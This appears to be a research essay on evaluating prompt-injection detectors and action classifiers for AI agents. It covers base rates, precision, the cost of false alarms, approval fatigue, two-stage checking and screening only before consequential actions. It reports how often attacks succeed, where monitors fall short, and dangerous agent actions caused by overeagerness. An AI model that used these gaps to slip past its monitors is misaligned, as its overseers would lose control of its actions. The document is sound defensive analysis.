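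Reweighting assumes that attack scores and benign scores each keep the distribution they had in the test. It can't make up for too few benign items, because it only multiplies the false alarms that occurred. The choice of π₀ also affects how models rank. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, setting π₀ to 50% gave rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary average precision.

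**Objections to precision-recall area.** Average precision is a way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers prefer to AUROC when positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* argues against this by writing both as averages over thresholds t drawn from the scores of the attacks:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / P(score > t)

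Few items score above a strict threshold, so the area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to false alarms with high scores. If a detector ranks a benign item just above an attack, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are high. Which measure is better therefore depends on which errors matter to the user, not only on how rare attacks are.

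For an operator who can investigate only the highest-scoring pages, this supports using the precision-recall area, since no one would see the false alarms further down. The paper's other objection, that optimising this area can benefit groups with more positives at the expense of others, is harder to dismiss. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, repeatedly choosing whichever change most improved the overall precision-recall area favoured the 5% group. In the more realistic version, AUROC in the 1% group fell. A developer who selects detectors this way on mixed web traffic could improve detection on résumés, where injections are relatively common, and neglect banking pages, where they are rare but could do more damage.

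**B-ROC curves.** *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) proposes plotting the detection rate against precision at an assumed attack rate, with one point for each threshold. It calls this an intrusion detection operating characteristic. *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security* (Cárdenas, 2006) calls it a Bayesian ROC, or B-ROC. Pairing the detection rates of PromptShield's larger version with its precisions of 9%, 15%, 40% and 49% gives four points on such a curve.

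A precision-recall curve can be drawn for the operator's attack rate instead of the test set's. This spreads out the useful thresholds, which are crowded against the vertical axis of an ordinary ROC curve when attacks are rare. Showing the whole curve also guards against choosing a detector by precision alone, since a detector can approach 100% precision by flagging almost nothing. However, the curve requires an estimate of the attack rate. Where that rate is uncertain, as it is for web agents, one can draw a curve for each plausible value.

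**An information-theoretic score.** Gu and colleagues wanted a single number that does not require anyone to put a cost on errors. Their "intrusion detection capability" is the share of the uncertainty about an event that the detector removes:

C = (H(X) − H(X | A)) / H(X)

X indicates whether the event is an attack, and A indicates whether the detector raises an alarm. The entropy H(X) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π) measures the uncertainty about X before the detector screens the event, and H(X | A) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The score ranges from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one.

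Cárdenas and colleagues object that the score is hard to relate to anything an operator cares about, and their own example shows why. They consider a detector from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, with an attack rate of about one in 15,000. At the threshold with the highest score, 0.46, the detector has a detection rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 0.028%, and about 86% of its alarms would be false. BrowseSafe-Guard would score 0.52 at one attack in 1,000 pages, although 93% of its alarms would be false.

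They also show that maximising the score amounts to minimising an expected cost. In the DARPA example, the implied costs are 15.5 units for a missed intrusion and 0.22 for a false alarm. The formula calculates these costs from the probabilities alone, so they may not match the operator's actual losses.

### Cheaper ways to find the false-alarm rate

Testers can measure false alarms on a large run of ordinary pages by inspecting only the pages that the detector flags. At the screening costs that Chen and colleagues report for frontier models, 300,000 pages would cost between about $5,700 and $54,300 for one model, and a small fine-tuned detector should be much cheaper to run. The pages need not be free of attacks. A sample of this size would contain between three and 300 attacks at the rates that seem plausible for a general-purpose agent, and inspecting the flagged pages separates real attacks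 from false alarms. Even without inspection, the share of pages flagged is practically an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because any attacks the detector catches increase that share.

An operator whose detector is already running can estimate the false-alarm rate better by checking a random sample of its alarms. Suppose a detector has screened a million pages and flagged 1,500, and a reviewer finds that seven of 100 randomly chosen alarms are real. Precision is then about 7%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 14%. The false-alarm rate is 0.15% × 0.93, or 0.14%, and it is known to within about a tenth of its value, because the same interval implies that 86% to 97% of the alarms are false. A benchmark would need hundreds of thousands of labelled benign pages to estimate the rate this closely, and those pages might not resemble the traffic the detector screens.

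The same check gives an estimate of the attack rate. About 105 of the 1,500 alarms are real, so if the detector catches 80% of attacks, the million pages contained about 131 attacks, or one per 7,600 pages. Chen and colleagues' browser agent had produced about 603,000 flags. Checking a random 400 of them by hand would have given the classifier's precision to within about three percentage points and, combined with a count of the pages the agent had read, would have replaced much of the guesswork about π.

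Reviewers must be able to recognise an injection and may have to read private pages, so the operator will usually have to organise the check. The check also can't be used to measure how many attacks the detector misses. In the example, about 26 missed attacks are among the 998,500 pages without an alarm, and a reviewer who read 100 of those pages would almost certainly find none. Measuring the detection rate still requires tests with planted attacks, such as the existing benchmarks.

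## What an alarm costs and how precise it has to be

Benchmarks measure false alarms per page or passage, but users notice them per task, and one task can involve dozens of pages. If a detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless items is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

Liu and colleagues used this formula to convert a rate of 2.48% per passage into 15.5% per page. The table below applies it to whole tasks, using the false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured on HTML pages.

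| Detector | False-alarm rate per page | Harmless 5-page tasks with a false alarm | 20-page tasks | 100-page tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 0.83% | 4% | 15% | 57% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 7% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 19% | 56% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 54% | 95% | almost all |

At its main threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard would interrupt about 24% of harmless 20-page tasks. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per page, regardless of how common attacks are.

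Precision hardly changes when we count tasks instead of pages. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, about 198 of every 10,000 20-page tasks include at least one, and BrowseSafe-Guard raises an alarm in about 195 of those. It also raises false alarms in about 2,300 harmless tasks. Just under 8% of the tasks with an alarm contain an attack, compared with 7% of the pages with an alarm. Precision stays similar because grouping pages into tasks raises the attack rate and the false-alarm rate by similar factors. The same is true of Axelsson's user-days.

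In practice, a detector's errors are not independent, so Liu measured the effect directly on replayed tool outputs. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its benign outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
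| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The first version of Prompt Guard flags slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 but stops fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fall in the same tasks. The tasks are short, averaging 3.5 outputs in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench. A web agent that reads 20 pages gives a detector many more chances to err.

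### Alarms that go to people

Axelsson concludes that a detector with low precision is useless because he expects people to stop trusting its alarms. At his imagined site, the alarms go to one security officer, who probably has other duties. He assumes the officer loses faith in the alarms once about half of them are false. He also mentions old advice for burglars to tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be careless.

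There is now some evidence on this from AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session it replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

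A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one is in much the same position as Axelsson's officer at 2% precision. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment, and none of their own projects were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. And users may take a warning about a suspected attack more seriously than a routine request for permission.

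Suppose a user's agent reads 100 pages a day and BrowseSafe-Guard shows the user every alarm. The user would see one or two false alarms a day. A real alarm would come about every ten days if one page in 1,000 contains an attack, and about every three years if one page in 100,000 does. Few people would still be reading the alarms carefully by the time a real one came, so Axelsson's conclusion probably holds for alarms that users have to judge themselves.

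### Alarms that go to software

A program can respond to the thousandth alarm exactly as it did to the first, however many of the earlier alarms were false. The important factor is then how much is lost with each response to a false alarm.

Stopping the task is the most disruptive way to handle an alarm. A less disruptive way is to remove the suspicious content and let the agent continue. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, uses such a defence for comparison. The defence checks every new tool response with Prompt Guard 2 and replaces any flagged response with a notice that data was omitted.

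BrowseSafe, from Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, also replaces flagged content with a notice. According to Zhang and colleagues, if the page just seems to be missing, the agent may assume a temporary fault and try again. The notice explains what happened so that the agent can change course and inform the user. It omits the malicious text because the agent might still obey it, or repeat it in an answer that helps the attacker improve the next attempt.

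A false alarm then removes one page from the user's task, which may be trivial if the page is a search result but ends the purchase if it is the checkout page. Zhang and colleagues think that systems which handle interventions efficiently could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. At 5%, if errors are independent, the detector would remove at least one harmless page from 64% of 20-page tasks. That would be acceptable only if losing a page did almost no harm, and the paper doesn't report how often agents still complete their tasks.

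Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two milder responses to an alarm. Claude Code is a programming agent that also fetches web pages. When its injection detector flags a page, the agent still receives the page, with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. A separate classifier checks the agent's actions. If it blocks one, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a human, or stops if it has no way to ask.

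Anthropic says that a false alarm from the action classifier leads to "a single retry". If every false alarm ended the session, 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would end that way at the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. But at the same rate, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions.

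A warning disrupts the agent's task less than removing the page, but it also protects less because the agent still reads the injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection in Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model flagged the page when asked to classify it. A warning during the task might therefore help, though the team did not test one.

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which includes the warnings and the action classifier. Without these safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is weak evidence of how much the safeguards help.

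An agent can also continue under tighter restrictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a page comes close to triggering an alarm, the system should check the agent's later tool calls more strictly. They expect this to help but have not measured the benefit.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let c be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the average loss that the response averts when the alarm is real. If p is the precision, responding averts p × L per alarm on average and costs (1 − p) × c. It is worthwhile when

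p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

If a false alarm costs as much as an attack (L = c), precision has to exceed 50%. If an attack costs 99 times as much, precision only has to exceed 1%. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, BrowseSafe-Guard's precision is about 7%, so acting on its alarms is worthwhile if L is more than about 14 times c.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because L is an average over all real alarms, including those for injections the agent would have ignored. In Chen and colleagues' tests, at most 4% of unchanged injections succeeded. If 2% succeed and the others do no harm, the average successful attack has to do damage equal to 50 times L.

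| Attack rate | BrowseSafe-Guard's precision | Required L | Required damage if 2% of injections succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 1.4 × c | 68 × c |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 14 × c | 690 × c |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 140 × c | 6,900 × c |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 1,400 × c | 69,000 × c |

Suppose a false alarm costs the user 50 cents in lost time. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, acting on the alarms is worthwhile when a successful attack would do more than about $340 of damage. A hijacked email account or a fraudulent payment could easily exceed that. If only one page in 100,000 contains an attack, the damage has to exceed about $34,000. An attack on an agent that handles a company's payments might do that much damage, but an attack on one that compares hotel prices probably would not.

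Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 31% to 95% of the time. At those rates, with one attack in 1,000 pages, the required damage is only about 14 to 45 times c. These figures assume that the detector still catches 98% of attacks, which is optimistic if attackers adapt.

If the user is asked to approve the action after each alarm, c is small because answering takes only a few seconds. But if users refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a real alarm averts on average only 13.6% of the loss. With a precision of 7%, the loss at stake would then have to be about 100 times c, instead of 14 times, for the alarm to be worthwhile.

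When choosing a threshold, an operator should apply the rule to the extra alarms, because alarms can be worth raising on average even when the extra ones are not. On 100,000 HTML pages with 100 attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard's main threshold catches on average less than one more attack than the stricter threshold and raises about 520 more false alarms. Those extra alarms are worth raising only if L is more than 600 times c, although the average alarm is worth raising at 14 times c.

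### The cost argument in intrusion detection

Gaffney and Ulvila applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 2001, a year after Axelsson's journal paper. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate and extend it. They consider a required false-alarm rate like Axelsson's incomplete as a standard, because it leaves out the cost of mistakes. They set the cost of responding to a false alarm at 1 and the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion at C. In the notation used here, the expected cost per event is

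min{C × π × (1 − TPR), (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)} + min{C × π × TPR, (1 − π) × FPR}

The first term covers events without an alarm and the second covers events with one. In each case the operator either ignores the event or responds to it, and "min" takes the lower of the two costs. Responding to an alarm costs less than ignoring it when C × π × TPR exceeds (1 − π) × FPR, which is the same rule as before with C = L / c.

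Their example takes its attack rate from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, which had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, and assumes that C is 500. For a detector similar to one in that evaluation, the setting with the lowest expected cost catches 72% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 0.015%. By Bayes' theorem, only 24% of its alarms are real. A stricter setting catches 60% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 0.002%, so 66% of its alarms are real, but its expected cost is about 40% higher. An operator who required most alarms to be real would therefore choose the setting with the higher expected cost.

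This depends on the assumed C. If C is below about 17, the stricter setting costs less. Ulvila and Gaffney admit that companies are reluctant to share their cost data, and recommend that each organisation estimate its own costs.

Their formula also assumes that each response is equally effective, however many false alarms came before it. Axelsson worried that a tired officer would respond badly. When people handle the alarms, L in the cost rule falls as precision falls, so lowering the threshold can do more harm than the formula predicts. A constant L is more plausible when the response is automatic.

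*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes handling the base-rate problem differently, by waiting for a time after an alarm before acting on it. The paper calculates the best waiting time and a simpler approximation. In simulations, the approximation did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

A web agent could similarly keep reading after one alarm and stop only if more followed. But an injection may take effect at the agent's next step, and several alarms from one website may have the same harmless cause. Waiting is therefore safer while the agent is only reading than when it is about to send a message or pay.

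### Checking alarms a second time

A system can have a second detector check each flagged page instead of waiting for more alarms. Suppose BrowseSafe-Guard screens 100,000 pages, 100 of which contain attacks, and Claude Opus 5.5 checks only the pages BrowseSafe-Guard flags. The system raises an alarm if both flag the page.

| | Attacks | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages screened | 100 | 99,900 |
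| Flagged by BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1,349 |
| Also flagged by Opus 5.5, if errors are independent | 78 | 54 |

Precision rises from 7% to 59%, while the detection rate falls from 98% to about 78%. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratios of 73 and 20 multiply to about 1,440. But at one attack per 100,000 pages, precision would still be only 1.4%.

The 59% precision holds only if the two detectors err independently. If Opus repeated BrowseSafe-Guard's verdict on a tenth of the flagged pages and judged the others independently, precision would fall to 30%. If it did so on half of them, precision would fall to 11%. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore recommends a second check that differs from the first in some important way, such as one that uses another company's model or a different kind of evidence.

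Two experiments suggest that a related model can still be useful. Claude Code's action classifier uses the same model twice, with almost the same prompt. The model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length about the actions it flagged.

| Claude Code's action classifier | Quick check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed dangerous actions, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
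| Missed attempts to leak data, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The likelihood ratio on the real cases rises from 11 to about 208. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from 1% to 17%. In exchange, more dangerous actions go undetected. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on injections in legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the documents, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 checked those it flagged. The measured false-alarm rate fell to zero, and detection stayed at 90%. A stricter threshold, which flagged documents only when Haiku was at least 95% confident, did worse on both measures. It left a false-alarm rate of 0.53% and reduced detection to 84%.

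With a second check, false alarms from the first detector also do little harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* notes that the first filter blocks nothing by itself, and each of its false alarms only triggers one more check, which takes about a second with a language model. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. Running it on the 100,000 pages in the example above would cost $18, and sending the 1,447 flagged pages to a frontier model would cost between $27 and $261, depending on the model. Screening all 100,000 pages with the frontier model would cost between about $1,900 and $18,100. Operators can therefore give the first detector a loose threshold so that it misses few attacks, as Anthropic does with its quick check.

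Some designs send only uncertain cases to the second model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a low-compute classifier that passes items scoring between two thresholds to a prompted language model. Moving the thresholds changes how many items are passed on and so how much extra computation the system needs. Zhang and colleagues also propose forwarding borderline pages to slower reasoning models.

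Rechecking only borderline scores saves money, but it leaves some of an injection detector's worst false alarms uncorrected. *PIDS-Bench* found that many hard negatives get very high scores, so it is safer to recheck every alarm.

### Screening only before consequential actions

Running checks only at points where attacks are more likely can also raise precision. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose this for fraudulent video and voice calls in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. They consider a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of honest calls alone. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3% of its interventions are against attacks. If checking only at high-value decision points raised the attack rate to one in 100, the figure would be 47.6%. They add that an extra phone call before a large transfer may be worth making despite many false alarms, but blocking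 routine calls would not be.

For a web agent, the equivalent is to check payments, messages and account changes instead of every page. Suppose an agent carries out 5,000 tasks of 20 pages each, and 100 of the 100,000 pages contain an injection. Two of the injections lead the agent to attempt a harmful action. One task in ten also involves a legitimate payment, message or account change, or 500 in total. A detector with the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier would on average catch 1.7 of the two harmful actions and raise two false alarms, a precision of about 45%. BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,350 false alarms if it screened every page of these tasks.

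Each real alarm also prevents more harm on average, because it stops an attack that has already misled the agent, and the real alarms no longer include the 98% of injections that would have failed anyway. If every task ended in a consequential action, there would be 20 false alarms and precision would be 8%, but acting on the alarms would still be worthwhile if a harmful action did more than 12 times as much damage as a false alarm.

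These error rates come from a programming agent, and most of the dangerous actions in the test came from overeagerness, not hijacking. Claude Code does screen selectively in this way. Its action classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files in the user's project, but it does check shell commands, web requests and most other actions with effects outside the project. Its injection detector still scans what the agent reads.

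Selective screening works only if harm requires an action that the system checks. An injection that changes a hotel's price or slants a summary can mislead the user without making the agent do anything unusual. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer (81% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 41% against Claude Sonnet 5) than when the agent had to change something in an application (29% and 8%). An operator who screens only before consequential actions avoids most false alarms but leaves users exposed to the attacks that succeeded most often in these tests.
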